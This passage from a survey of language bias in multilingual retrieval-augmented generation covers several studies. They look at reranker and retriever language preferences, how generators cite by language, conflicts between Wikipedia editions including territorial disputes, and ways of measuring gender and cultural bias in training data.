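The best groups came from many languages, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the reranker's language bias is a major bottleneck. But the gap of nearly 15 points is an upper limit, because the method picks the best answer after seeing the scores. If the passages in each of three languages independently gave a correct answer half the time, the best of the three would be correct 87.5% of the time, even though no language was better than another. Sorting the same passages into random groups would show how much of the gap comes from having several attempts.

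Their main example also fits the conclusion poorly. Asked who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the generator wrongly answered Milla Jovovich. A German passage names the actress, Maïwenn, but the reranker put it tenth. The five passages the generator read were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, so the reranker ranked the useful passage too low without filling the list with English.

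Wang and colleagues then trained the reranker to correct the bias with a method called LAURA. Like the reranker correction for gender, LAURA learns from the answers each document leads to, but it favours documents that lead to good answers, whatever their language. It more than halved the distance between the mix of languages the BGE reranker chose and the mix in the best groups, but the answers improved by only one point. If language bias caused most of the gap, one would expect a larger improvement.

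### Which documents the generator cites

Even with a balanced set of passages, the generator may rely on some languages more than others. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues tested this in *Linguistic Nepotism* (2026), using English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, citing numbered English documents. The researchers checked the citations and kept 792 statements, each supported by one document.

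They then gave another model the documents and a statement, and checked whether it predicted the number of the correct document. They repeated this with the correct document translated into each of eight languages and the others left in English. The content stayed the same, so a difference in accuracy should reflect the document's language.

| Language of the correct document | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 14B | Aya 23 8B |
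|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 86.2% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| French | 77.4% | 79.0% | 76.0% | 48.5% |
| Korean | 69.2% | 77.5% | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 74.0% | 54.7% | 22.4% |

All six models were most accurate when the document was in English, and accuracy usually fell most when it was in Swahili or Bengali. Some of the drop occurred because the document was the only one not in English. When the researchers translated all the documents into Swahili, Llama's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.3%, still well below its English score.

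Ki and colleagues call this a preference, but it may partly be a difference in comprehension, because matching an English statement to a Swahili document is harder than matching it to an English one. The effect on users is similar either way, since the model credits the Swahili source less often.

When questions and statements were in one of the other eight languages, the models tended to favour documents in the same language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in that language and the other documents were in English.

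Ki and colleagues also tested whether models would cite an irrelevant English passage instead of a relevant one in another language. They used 231 English questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Translating the relevant passage lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48 combinations, usually by a few percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 97.4% with two English passages to 92.6% when the relevant one was in Spanish.

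These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that language influences citations more than relevance does. Four of the six models still chose the relevant passage at least 86% of the time in every language. The largest drop, from 73.6% to 56.7%, was for Aya 23 8B with Swahili, which the model does not officially support. Models sometimes cite irrelevant English sources over relevant non-English ones, but this was uncommon among the stronger models in this test.

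### How much of the preference comes from the test questions

Park and Lee, who invented MLRS, also contributed to the strongest criticism of it. In the paper that introduced the query-rewriting system DELTA, they and two colleagues argue that most of the apparent preference for English arises because more of the evidence is in English.

In MKQA, the pages marked as containing the answers come from the English Wikipedia. Park and colleagues counted each question once per language and checked which editions had the marked page. The English edition had it in 73.3% of cases, while none of the six other editions they list had it in more than 1.4%. Even a retriever with no language preference would return mostly English passages for such questions.

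Topics are also tied to particular languages. For example, a question about when Hong Kong returned to China contains names that match Chinese articles especially well, so a test with many such questions would make a retriever seem to favour Chinese.

To correct for this, Park and colleagues used a regression to predict the MLRS of each pair of query and document languages. The predictors included how often each document language appeared in the top 50 results, the size of its Wikipedia edition, the typical length of its passages, how often it had the marked page, and how many questions concerned its culture. The corrected score, called Debiased Language Preference (DeLP), is

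DeLP = MLRS − predicted MLRS + average MLRS

Suppose a pair has an MLRS of 47, the regression predicts 44, and the average over all pairs is 38. Its DeLP is then 41, which is 3 points above average. The table compares documents in the query's language with English ones, using scores averaged over three ranking models.

| Query language | MLRS: own language | MLRS: English | DeLP: own language | DeLP: English |
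|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

After the correction, English loses most of its advantage, and Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally prefer documents in the language of the query. Their corrected figures show this preference for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries. However, Korean queries favour Japanese documents by a fraction of a point, and French, Italian and Spanish queries still favour English ones.

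The corrected scores may also be unreliable. For French, Italian and Spanish queries, Chinese documents score higher than documents in the query's own language, which is hard to believe. Park and colleagues attribute the strong results for English and Chinese to the ranking models' training data, which for BGE-M3 is 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese, but such training could itself make the models prefer those languages.

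The correction may also remove part of the preference it is meant to isolate. If a retriever favours English, more English documents will appear in its top 50 results, but the regression treats their frequency there as separate from the retriever's preference and subtracts its effect. The regression also has a term for pairs in which the query and document languages match, which could hide some of the preference for documents in the query's language.

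The criticism is still damaging to the original MLRS result, because the raw scores closely followed the availability of evidence (a correlation of about 0.91). It also applies to any simple count of retrieved languages, such as the one for CORA. It is less damaging to *All Languages Matter*, which also uses MKQA but compares the answers produced from passages in different languages. That study suggests that Park and colleagues overstate how far the evidence is confined to English. A count based on marked English pages can miss passages like the German one naming Maïwenn, which contained the answer.

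The criticism does not apply to *Linguistic Nepotism*, because Ki and colleagues used the same documents in every language. But they studied generators, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their own correction covers only retrievers.

### Tests with the same text in every language

A cleaner way to test a retriever is to give it the same passages in every language, so that the evidence is balanced. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 retrievers this way. One of its collections has 240 paragraphs, each in 12 languages, and questions in the same 12. The paper measures how often the version in the question's language scores highest among the 12 versions of the correct paragraph. If language had no effect on the scores, this would happen about 8% of the time.

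The table also gives search quality (NDCG), counting all versions of the correct paragraph as equally relevant.

| Retriever | Query-language version first | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 Large | 99.9% | 69.9 |
| BM25 | 98.8% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 76.5% | 92.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4% | 88.1 |
| pplx-embed-v1 4B | 51.5% | 94.9 |
| LaBSE | 24.0% | 64.7 |

Every retriever favoured the question's language more than chance would predict, including BGE-M3, which both Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used. This supports the main conclusion of Park and colleagues without relying on their regression. The strength of the preference varied so much that one retriever's result is little help in predicting another's. The test also does not rule out some preference for English, because the percentages do not show which language came first when the question's language did not.

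Retrievers that more strongly favoured passages in the question's language tended to have lower search quality. Multilingual E5 Large almost always put the right version of a paragraph first, but it often ranked irrelevant passages in the question's language above correct ones in other languages. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measured this effect directly by removing the relevant documents from the top 20 results and counting the languages of the rest.

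### When favouring a language is reasonable

If two passages contain the same information, most users are better served by the one they can read. A Korean user, for example, may have to take an English source on trust. Jang and colleagues cite studies of working search engines in which users preferred results in the language of their query.

The generator also benefits from passages in the language of the question. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B the correct passage either in English or in the language of the question. For non-English questions, the English passage made the model less accurate and less likely to answer in the right language. In a similar test by Park and Lee, Aya Expanse 8B scored 49.7 on Korean questions with all the passages translated into Korean, and 38.1 with them translated into English.

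For local topics, favouring the local language can also improve the evidence a system retrieves. A Korean-language article on a Korean festival is likely to have more detail than an English one and to use the names that people search for. The right language depends on the topic as well as the user, since an English speaker asking about the festival might also need the Korean article.

A preference for documents in the user's language harms users when it hides better evidence in other languages. A Korean speaker asking about a Brazilian law may get Korean passages that mention Brazil but not the law. The preference can also keep users from learning that sources in different languages disagree. Speakers of languages with small Wikipedia editions are most at risk, because their edition is the least likely to contain the answer.

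The effect may extend to shopping. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that an AI search service gave different commercial recommendations depending on the language of the question. The service returned no citations, so the researchers could not tell whether retrieval was the cause.

### Comparing the remedies

Translating the whole collection into one language removes the source of the problem, but it is slow. In Lawrie and colleagues' study, a retriever trained only on English scored 0.390 for search quality (mean average precision) on the original documents and 0.453 on English translations of them. A retriever trained on several languages scored 0.442 on the originals, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.453. It processed each document in under 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds when translation was included. For these five European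 languages, multilingual training gave the better balance of search quality and speed.

Another option is to translate only the retrieved passages. Park and Lee's DKM-RAG translates them into the user's language and adds a second copy that a language model has rewritten using its own knowledge. In their tests, it raised Aya Expanse's score on Korean questions from 40.6 to 55.0. The method performed much worse when Park and colleagues retested it with larger generators. The table gives average character 3-gram recall for questions in Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai.

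| Method | Qwen3 235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 48.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Passages translated into English | 47.0 | 42.6 | 49.4 |
| DKM-RAG | 46.2 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Question translated into English | 58.8 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| DELTA | 62.7 | 56.2 | 58.0 |

Translating the question worked much better than translating the passages. DELTA, which keeps the original question alongside the translation, did best with all three generators. It also found the marked page for 1,235 of 16,828 queries where the English translation alone had missed it.

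The size of DELTA's advantage is less certain. With Qwen3, all the improvement over no translation came from the five languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Scores fell slightly for Spanish and German, and from 70.1 to 63.9 for English. Because the measure compares characters, a change in the language or script of the answers could affect the scores as much as better evidence would. MKQA also favours any method that searches in English, for the reasons Park and colleagues give.

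Some of the gain comes from the generator rather than from retrieval. When the researchers kept the passages fixed and gave the generator an English translation alongside the original question, the average score rose from 63.1 to 71.6. The generator also seems to handle English questions better, which weakens their argument that searching in English works mainly because the evidence is in English.

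Retraining the reranker with LAURA improved average scores by one to two points. The gains were statistically significant in ten of the 13 languages, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. LAURA needs no translation when a user asks a question, so it takes little compute to run once trained.

Developers can also translate a question into several languages, search with each version and merge the ranked lists, or adjust the embeddings to remove information about language. *LANGSAE EDITING* reports that its adjustment retrieved more relevant documents and that fewer irrelevant ones in the query's language crowded the results. *SHIFT* (2026) warns that such adjustments can also remove some of the meaning, and that extra processing of the query slows searches. Removing all language information would also leave a retriever with no basis for choosing the version of a passage that the user can read.

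## When Wikipedia's language editions omit facts or contradict each other

Wikipedia's language editions often differ in the facts they contain. An article in one language may omit a fact that its counterpart in another includes, or give a different version of it. If a system favours documents in the user's language, the language of a question can then change what the user learns, as well as which source the system cites. This preference does little harm when documents in other languages contain the same facts.

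### Why the editions differ

Wikipedia has an edition for each language, not for each country. In *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, Johnson and Lescak (2022), who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, explain that the English, French and Arabic editions have editors from many countries, while the Japanese and Croatian editions are much more closely tied to a single country. They cite evidence that a varied group of editors helps keep articles neutral. Without one, articles about history and politics can become badly slanted.

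Editors also depend on published sources. When few sources are available in their language or online, editors may have to rely on foreign ones, so an article in the local language can still reflect an outsider's view. Editing communities disagree about which sources are reliable, which affects the topics they accept and the opinions they report. Some gaps, such as the shortage of women's biographies, appear in almost every edition, but coverage of places and cultures varies widely.

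Software also makes the editions differ. Bots have created many articles from databases, typically about towns, that repeat the same sentences with a different name and population. Machine translation can add articles even faster. The English Wikipedia lets only a few editors use its translation tool to create articles, but many smaller editions make the tool widely available.

Some small editions now consist largely of uncorrected machine translations. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were such translations. The article also reports that Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition after taking it over, because he thought it could not survive otherwise.

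Machine translation makes it harder to compare editions. If an article is an unedited translation from English, its agreement with the English article does not independently confirm the facts. A translation error can also create a contradiction that no editor intended.

### Different answers without conflicting facts

A system can give different answers in two languages even when the editions agree. In *Investigating Information Inconsistency in Multilingual Open-domain Question Answering*, Palta, An and colleagues (2022) asked a search engine how old one has to be to drink. In English, it returned a passage giving 21 as the national legal age. In Chinese, it returned one saying that people usually have to be 16 but that there is no legal minimum. Both could be right because the question did not name a country.

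They then tested a question-answering system much like CORA on Wikipedia in 13 languages. From about 5,000 questions, they selected 146 for which the top 20 passages included the correct answer in at least two languages. The system gave inconsistent answers to 66 of them, but the passages contained conflicting facts in only three of those cases. The other inconsistencies came from retrieval, reading or translation errors, or from answers that were more detailed in one language than in another.

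This selection made conflicts unlikely because the passages had to contain the correct answer. Palta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the highest-ranked passage in each language, whether or not it had the answer. Almost every question received inconsistent answers, mostly because the passages were irrelevant or incomplete. They found conflicting facts for four questions. One was about the population of Britain, and the passages gave figures for different years.

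The study used a system that is weak by current standards. It doesn't measure how often Wikipedia's editions contradict each other, but it shows that counting inconsistent answers is a poor way to find out. To learn how a system handles a conflict, researchers have to know what each document contains.

### Facts that have not reached the English edition

A generator can sometimes fill a gap in the retrieved passages with what it learned in training. *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) gave models no documents and tested whether they know less about subjects that first appeared in a language other than English.

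To find where a subject came from, they used Wikidata to link articles on the same subject across 342 editions, and treated the edition with the oldest article as the origin. For example, the article on Kusatsu Onsen, a Japanese hot spring, should appear first in Japanese. This method doesn't require experts to assign each fact to a culture, and it still works after editors in other languages have written about the subject.

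Haneda and colleagues chose eight languages that are each official in only one country, plus English for comparison. GPT-5 wrote questions from the articles, with the article's title as the answer, then translated them into English. Strict filtering left 623 questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of those from English articles, compared with 41% for Afrikaans, 27% for Japanese and 12% for Georgian. The other five models did much worse, and all five scored highest on the Pashto questions, though there were only 26. The two largest of the five, both versions of Qwen 3, did better on questions from English articles than on those from the remaining seven languages.

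The models also did better on subjects from another edition when those subjects had an English article. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy for the two languages that Haneda and colleagues also tested without translation. The figures for subjects without an English article are calculated from the published totals.

| Origin and language of question | With an English article | Without one |
|---|---|---|
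| Afrikaans, asked in English | 54% | 35% |
| Afrikaans, asked in Afrikaans | 46% | 42% |
| Japanese, asked in English | 52% | 21% |
| Japanese, asked in Japanese | 68% | 30% |

One explanation is that models learn many of their facts from English text. Another is that subjects with an English article are probably also better known, and so easier in any language. Haneda and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. A fairer comparison would match subjects by fame, for example by page views in their original edition.

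The marking may add to the difference when the questions are in English. If a subject has an English article, the accepted answers include its title. Otherwise, they depend more on machine translation, which turned the name of one Japanese river into "Ageless River", so the marking program rejected GPT-5's answer, "Furo River". A manual check found that 14 of the 79 Japanese answers marked wrong were right. Spelling can't explain all of the difference, because it persists when the questions are in Japanese, but the difference nearly disappears for Afrikaans. Only 19 Japanese and 24 Afrikaans questions came from subjects with an English article.

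The creation date is a reasonable but imperfect guide to origin. Of the 108 Japanese questions, 96 concerned subjects that came from Japan. The Ukrainian sample included a protein, and the Pashto sample included Luxembourg because a missing link hid older articles about it. Because the method dates articles rather than individual facts, it would also miss a fact that a Korean editor added last year to an old article.

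### When only one article has the fact

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces individual facts with a test called WALDO, which pairs English with French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. Rules and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, filtered Wikipedia edits made since 2020 and kept those that added a fact still in the article but missing from its English counterpart. Only about 0.3% of edits passed because the filters were strict, so this figure is not an estimate of how much the English edition lacks.

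The model then wrote each question in both languages, producing 11,888 pairs. One question was who co-wrote a book about crime films with the South Korean professor Lee Soo-jung. The Korean article named Lee Da-hye, but the English article did not mention the book's co-author.

Ki and colleagues gave eight models the complete Korean and English articles, in random order, and asked each question once in Korean and once in English, changing nothing else. They used only facts from after each model's training data ended and dropped any question the model could answer without the articles. This left between 968 and 5,129 pairs per model.

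They measured agreement with the fact in the non-English article:

agreement = 100 × (answers that match the fact) / (all answers)

agreement gap = agreement when asked in the article's language − agreement when asked in English

If a model is asked the same 100 questions in Korean and in English, and it gives the Korean article's answer to 90 of them in Korean and 75 in English, the agreement gap is 15 percentage points. A model whose answers didn't depend on the language of the question would have a gap of zero.

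When the English article merely lacked the fact, the three open-weight models, each with eight billion parameters, had gaps of 12 to 18 points. The five models that the paper classes as closed-source mostly found the fact in either language. GPT-5.5 had an average gap of 0.3 points, but GPT-4o had gaps of about 10 points for Chinese and Japanese. The closed models are also newer or larger than the open ones, so these results are weak evidence about open models in general.

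This helps a user whose own edition is incomplete only if the retriever finds the other article, a step that WALDO's main test leaves out.

### When the two articles conflict

To create conflicts, GPT-5.6 Terra inserted a false version of each fact into the English article. In the Korean example, it changed Lee Da-hye to Kim Da-hye. In another, it moved the opening date of a YouTube channel for the Japanese character Cinnamoroll from 3 March to 7 April 2023. A second model checked that the altered article supported the false answer.

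The agreement gap rose to 55.7 points on average. The table shows each model's gap in points. The first two columns are averages over the five languages. The last column comes from a reversed test, in which the English article had the original fact and the other article had the false one.

| Model | English lacks the fact | Articles conflict | Conflict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 69.0 | −65.3 |
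| Qwen 3 8B | 12.1 | 52.8 | −52.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 52.3 | −45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 50.7 | −52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 51.4 | −52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 48.3 | −50.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 52.4 | −53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 | −56.1 |

In the reversed test, the gaps changed sign and stayed about the same size, so the models were following the article in the question's language. If they had favoured the non-English article or detected the false sentences, they would have chosen the same version whatever the language of the question.

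Trouble reading foreign text can't explain the result either, at least for the closed models, because they found the same facts in the same foreign articles when the English article offered no alternative. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap in that test but one of the two largest in the conflict test. Reading foreign sources better evidently doesn't stop a model from favoring a source in the user's language.

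Ki and colleagues also checked whether the preference came from the articles' length or order, the similarity of their embeddings to the question's, or the topic's ties to a particular culture. None of these consistently explained it. The pattern was similar when they added four more documents from the web, though they tried this on only 100 questions.

The size of the effect may still depend on the instructions. The prompt limited the answer to one sentence and a citation to the single most relevant document, which left little room to mention a conflict. Choosing the source that the user could read was also a sensible way to decide between equally relevant documents. The experiment shows which version a model picks when its answer must be brief, but not whether it would report the disagreement if given more space or told to do so.

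The conflicts were also artificial. Each involved one recent detail, such as a name, number or date, and the false version had no source. Real editions can disagree because their editors trust different newspapers or because one article is out of date, and the text may contain clues about which edition to believe.

### What fine-tuning changes

Ki and colleagues tried to remove the preference from the three open-weight models. Switching off the eight attention heads most closely associated with it reduced the gap by only about 5 points. Fine-tuning a small set of additional weights reduced it far more. They trained these weights to make the original answer more likely when the question was in English, and in one version also to make the false answer less likely.

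That version cut the gap from 63.0 points to 1.5 for Llama, from 59.0 to 1.4 for Qwen and from 58.8 to 0.9 for Aya. (The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction as 61.5%, but this is the drop in points. The percentage reduction is about 98%.) The gap narrowed because the models improved, not because they became equally bad in both languages. Llama's agreement with the original fact rose from 16% to 84% in English, and from 79% to 86% in the other languages.

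It is unclear what the models learned. In the main experiment, the correct fact was always in the non-English article, so a model could do well by always trusting that article. Fine-tuning also worked when the correct fact was always in the English article instead, but the models might have learned to recognise sentences that GPT-5.6 had written. Neither shortcut would help with a real disagreement, where developers often don't know which version is right. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the training requires knowing the desired answer in advance.

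### Conflicting accounts of an invented war

Each WALDO question has a short factual answer. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, also tested conflicts of opinion, using 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war. Two sets of documents gave different facts about the festival and took opposite sides in the war. The researchers translated both sets, so either account could appear in English, German, Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. Because the people and places were invented, the models could not have learned about them in training.

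Each generator received a question and one document from each set. The researchers compared its answer with the answers it gave when it had only one of the documents. On average, 42% of answers came from the document in the question's language and 30% from a document in another language. Only 9% combined the two, and 20% matched neither.

The type of question made a difference:

| Question | From the question's language | From another language |
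|---|---|---|
| Broad, about the festival | 57% | 25% |
| About a fact on which the documents conflict | 35% | 12% |
| About a fact that only one document has | 41% | 40% |
| Neutral, about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Seeking support for one side in the war | 43% | 36% |

The third row, like WALDO, shows that a document's language matters little when only that document has the answer. The first row is more worrying, because people who are new to a subject tend to ask broad questions. To ask a more specific one, they would already need to know what the foreign-language source contains.

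The older models in this study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had a weaker preference than those in WALDO, but the figures are not comparable. Sharma and colleagues scored many answers by their similarity to a reference text, using cutoffs they set by hand, and about a fifth of the answers did not fit any category. All the translations came from Google Translate, so the test also leaves out differences in how writers in each language would tell the story.

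### Real disputes over territory

Territorial disputes provide real conflicts to test with. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built BordIRLines, a test with 720 questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. Each question asks which country a territory belongs to, and is written in the languages of the countries that claim it. For Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco also claims, the languages are Spanish and Arabic, plus English.

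The system retrieved ten real Wikipedia passages per question. Li and colleagues varied the languages it could search, and measured how often the answers agreed:

consistency = 100 × (pairs of languages with the same answer) / (all pairs of languages)

If a model answers "Vietnam" in Vietnamese and Malay but "China" in Chinese, one of the three pairs of answers matches, so the consistency score is 33. Random answers would score 43.5 on average, because most territories have only two claimants.

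| Model | No passages | Question's language | All relevant languages | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| Command-R 35B | 66.4 | 75.2 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Command-R 7B | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.6 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 79.2 |

All five models answered more consistently when given passages in all the relevant languages than when given passages only in the question's language, which supports searching across editions. The benefit over using no passages is less certain, since consistency fell for Command-R 7B and slightly for GPT-4o mini.

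Li and colleagues also measured geopolitical bias. Let C be the percentage of answers naming the country that controls a territory when the question is in that country's language, and N the same percentage in the other claimants' languages. Then

bias = 100 × (C − N) / N

For GPT-4o without passages, C was 77.4 and N was 67.7, so the bias was 14.3. Passages in the question's language lowered it to 12.4, and passages in all the relevant languages lowered it to 2.4. The researchers conclude that retrieval reliably reduces this bias, but in their full results, Command-R 7B's bias rose from 3.5 without passages to 40.9 with passages in all the relevant languages.

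This measure works only for territories with a known controller. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), which introduced the questions, lists one for only 161 of the 251 territories. The measure is also based on control rather than legal ownership, so a model that always named the occupying power would have a bias of zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overstated the problem of conflicts between languages. WALDO's results make that hard to accept, but the two studies differ in how much their source texts conflicted. WALDO's articles always contradicted each other on the exact point of the question. In BordIRLines, a language model judged only 21.5% of the retrieved passages to be directly about the dispute, and many of those were neutral. A model could therefore give consistent answers because the passages contained little conflicting information.

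Unlike WALDO, BordIRLines can show how a system behaves with passages that people might actually retrieve. But changing the language of a BordIRLines question may also change the passages, their quality and the opinions in them, so one can't attribute a different answer to language alone. The models had also already seen information about these disputes in training. WALDO and *Faux Polyglot* avoid both problems by controlling the documents and using facts the models had not seen. None of the three measures how often Wikipedia's editions conflict.

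One example from BordIRLines, which is close to WALDO's design, shows that the same source can lead to different answers in different languages. The retriever found the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, for questions in every language. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's when asked in Chinese.

### What a fair answer would be

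These studies differ in what they treat as a good answer. WALDO's training rewards the original fact, *Faux Polyglot* aims for an answer drawn from both documents, and BordIRLines measures agreement without specifying which answer is right. The appropriate answer depends on why the editions differ.

If one edition is wrong, users in every language should get the correct account. A YouTube channel has only one opening date, for example, so presenting an error as a second opinion would mislead people. A system could check the sources each article cites or look for another source. The edition closest to the subject may be a good first guess, since a Korean article is more likely to name a Korean book's authors correctly, whichever language the user speaks.

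The local account is also right when the answer varies by place, as the drinking age does. But a user's language doesn't reliably indicate their location. A Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles, so the system should name the country it has assumed or ask the user. Similarly, giving the year with each population figure would show that seemingly conflicting figures are both correct.

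The local account is the worst choice for political disputes. Spanish speakers would read that Ceuta is Spanish and Arabic speakers that it is Moroccan, and neither would learn that the other side disagrees. The editions most closely tied to one country may also be the least neutral about its borders.

A single answer for everyone avoids this, but consistency alone is a poor measure of fairness. In BordIRLines, searching only English passages gave the most consistent answers for three of the five models in the table. A developer who optimised for consistency could therefore remove every other language's sources. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's geopolitical bias was higher with English passages alone (10.9) than with passages in all the relevant languages (2.4). Even when the search covered all those languages, about 94% of the passages retrieved for English questions were in English,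 so English speakers got little variety.

Answers about territorial disputes should usually report the disagreement. A good answer about Ceuta would state that Spain governs the city and Morocco claims it. This doesn't require treating all claims as equally strong. An answer about Crimea should say, whether in Russian, Ukrainian or English, that Russia annexed it in 2014 and that Ukraine and much of the international community reject the annexation.

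Current tests don't reward this. BordIRLines requires the model to choose one country and forbids answers such as "All" or "None". *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) describes a method where the model weighs opposing arguments before answering. On questions from the same set of disputes, the method raised GPT-4o's agreement with the controlling country by 15% for English questions, and agreement across three languages by 19.6%, compared with ordinary RAG. But the score still depends on naming the controlling country, so it can't show whether users would see the arguments.

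A better test would let the model answer at normal length. It would score whether the answer mentions each substantial account and attributes it correctly, and whether the model gives the same information in every language. It would also need cases where one edition is wrong, to catch models that report a dispute where there is none.

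## Why bias in training data is hard to measure

WALDO and *Faux Polyglot* could trace answers to specific documents because the researchers had prepared the documents themselves. Outsiders have no such control over a commercial model's training text. Researchers still attribute many biases to that text, including the male bias of search models and GPT-5's trouble with subjects that have no English article. To confirm this, they would have to measure the bias in the text and then show that it changed the model's behaviour.

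### Counting gendered nouns in 55 languages

In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) describe a program that counts gendered nouns in 55 languages. They started with about ten common English nouns in each of three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the list, moved words to another class where the meaning required it, and added grammatical and formal variants. Estonian nouns change with their role in the sentence, so the Estonian list is seven times as long as the average. The classes are based on meaning, so German "Mädchen" (girl) counts as feminine although it is grammatically neuter.

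The program splits a text into words, looks for matches and computes a score for each class:

score = 100 × (matching words) / (all words)

"My mother was a nurse" has five words and one feminine match, so its feminine score is 20. Scores for real text are far lower because most words don't refer to people. The table gives results for two sets of translated test sentences, FLORES (from Wikipedia) and NTREX (from the news), and for a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

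| Text | English: feminine / masculine | Average over languages: feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.121 / 0.065 | 0.128 / 0.144 |
| NTREX | 0.166 / 0.203 | 0.180 / 0.224 |
| Common Crawl | 0.120 / 0.115 | 0.212 / 0.260 |

Masculine nouns were more common on average in all three collections. Sixteen of 54 languages, including Spanish, French and Italian, leaned masculine in every collection. The direction could also depend on the type of text. Lithuanian, for example, leaned masculine in the news and feminine on the web.

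The program that counts gendered words finds a match in only about one sentence or document in ten. It doesn't count pronouns, names or job titles, such as "she" or "actress". It also ignores context, so a Vietnamese news story about a sale three years ago adds to the masculine count because "ba" means both "father" and "three". Spanish "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents". Lithuanian has no single word for "siblings", so a translator has to write "brothers and sisters". Translators also add gender where the original has none. For example, an English headline about a shark that injured a 13-year-old was translated into Spanish with the word "niño" (boy).

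Muller and colleagues warn against comparing scores between languages. In their results for FLORES, which has the same sentences in every language, feminine nouns made up 14% of the gendered matches in Hungarian, 65% in English and 79% in Maltese. The sentences describe the same people, so these differences must come from the languages, the translators or the word lists. The program is more useful for comparing two collections in one language, such as Hungarian news and Hungarian web pages.

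### Counting facts about Western countries

Culture has no words to count the way gender has "mother" and "father", so Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, used countries as a proxy. They examined LAMA and X-FACTR, two sets of facts that researchers use to test language models' factual knowledge, for example by having a model complete "The capital of England is ___". Both sets come from T-REx, a collection of 11 million Wikidata facts that a program had matched to the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles.

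Keleg and Magdy selected 26 types of fact about people or places and counted those that involved a citizen of, or a place in, any of 21 Western countries (the paper names only 20). These made up 57.1% of the facts of those types in T-REx, 62.7% in X-FACTR and 63.6% in LAMA. Roughly a tenth of the world's population lives in these countries.

These are collections of test questions, not training data. They give only a rough idea of what the English Wikipedia covers, because a fact enters T-REx only if Wikidata records it and the program finds a match. Nationality is also a crude guide to culture, since this method counts a fact about a French novelist who writes about Algeria as Western.

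A skewed test can also misrepresent a model. In the multilingual version of LAMA, "French" is the right answer to 60% of the questions about people's native language, so a model could seem well informed by always answering "French". On questions about religion, mBERT scored 23.1% in Arabic but only 1.5% in English. The English questions ended in "the ___ religion", where "Muslim" or "Christian" fits naturally, but the answer key mostly listed "Islam" or "Christianity".

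To make a fairer test, Keleg and Magdy collected 78,259 facts. They paired Western countries with Arab, Asian or South American ones and took up to 1,000 facts of each type from each side. mBERT still did better on Western facts, so the imbalance in the older tests does not explain the gap. Models trained only on Arabic or Korean tended to do better on facts from their language's own region. Wikipedia was mBERT's only training text, and its coverage is one likely cause of mBERT's gap. The alphabet may be another, since more than 78% of mBERT's vocabulary is words and word pieces in Latin script.

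### When a common name is harder to recognise

If training data causes cultural bias in a simple way, a model should do better with names it has seen more often. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested this with 58,086 Arab and Western names of people, places, dishes and other things, each in Arabic and English. They inserted the names into real social media posts, translated the posts, and asked models to pick out the name. The models' training text is mostly secret, so Naous and Xu counted how often each name appears in mC4, a public collection of web pages in many languages. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

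| Names | In Arabic: Arab / Western | In English: Arab / Western |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% / 95.6% | 98.6% / 99.9% |
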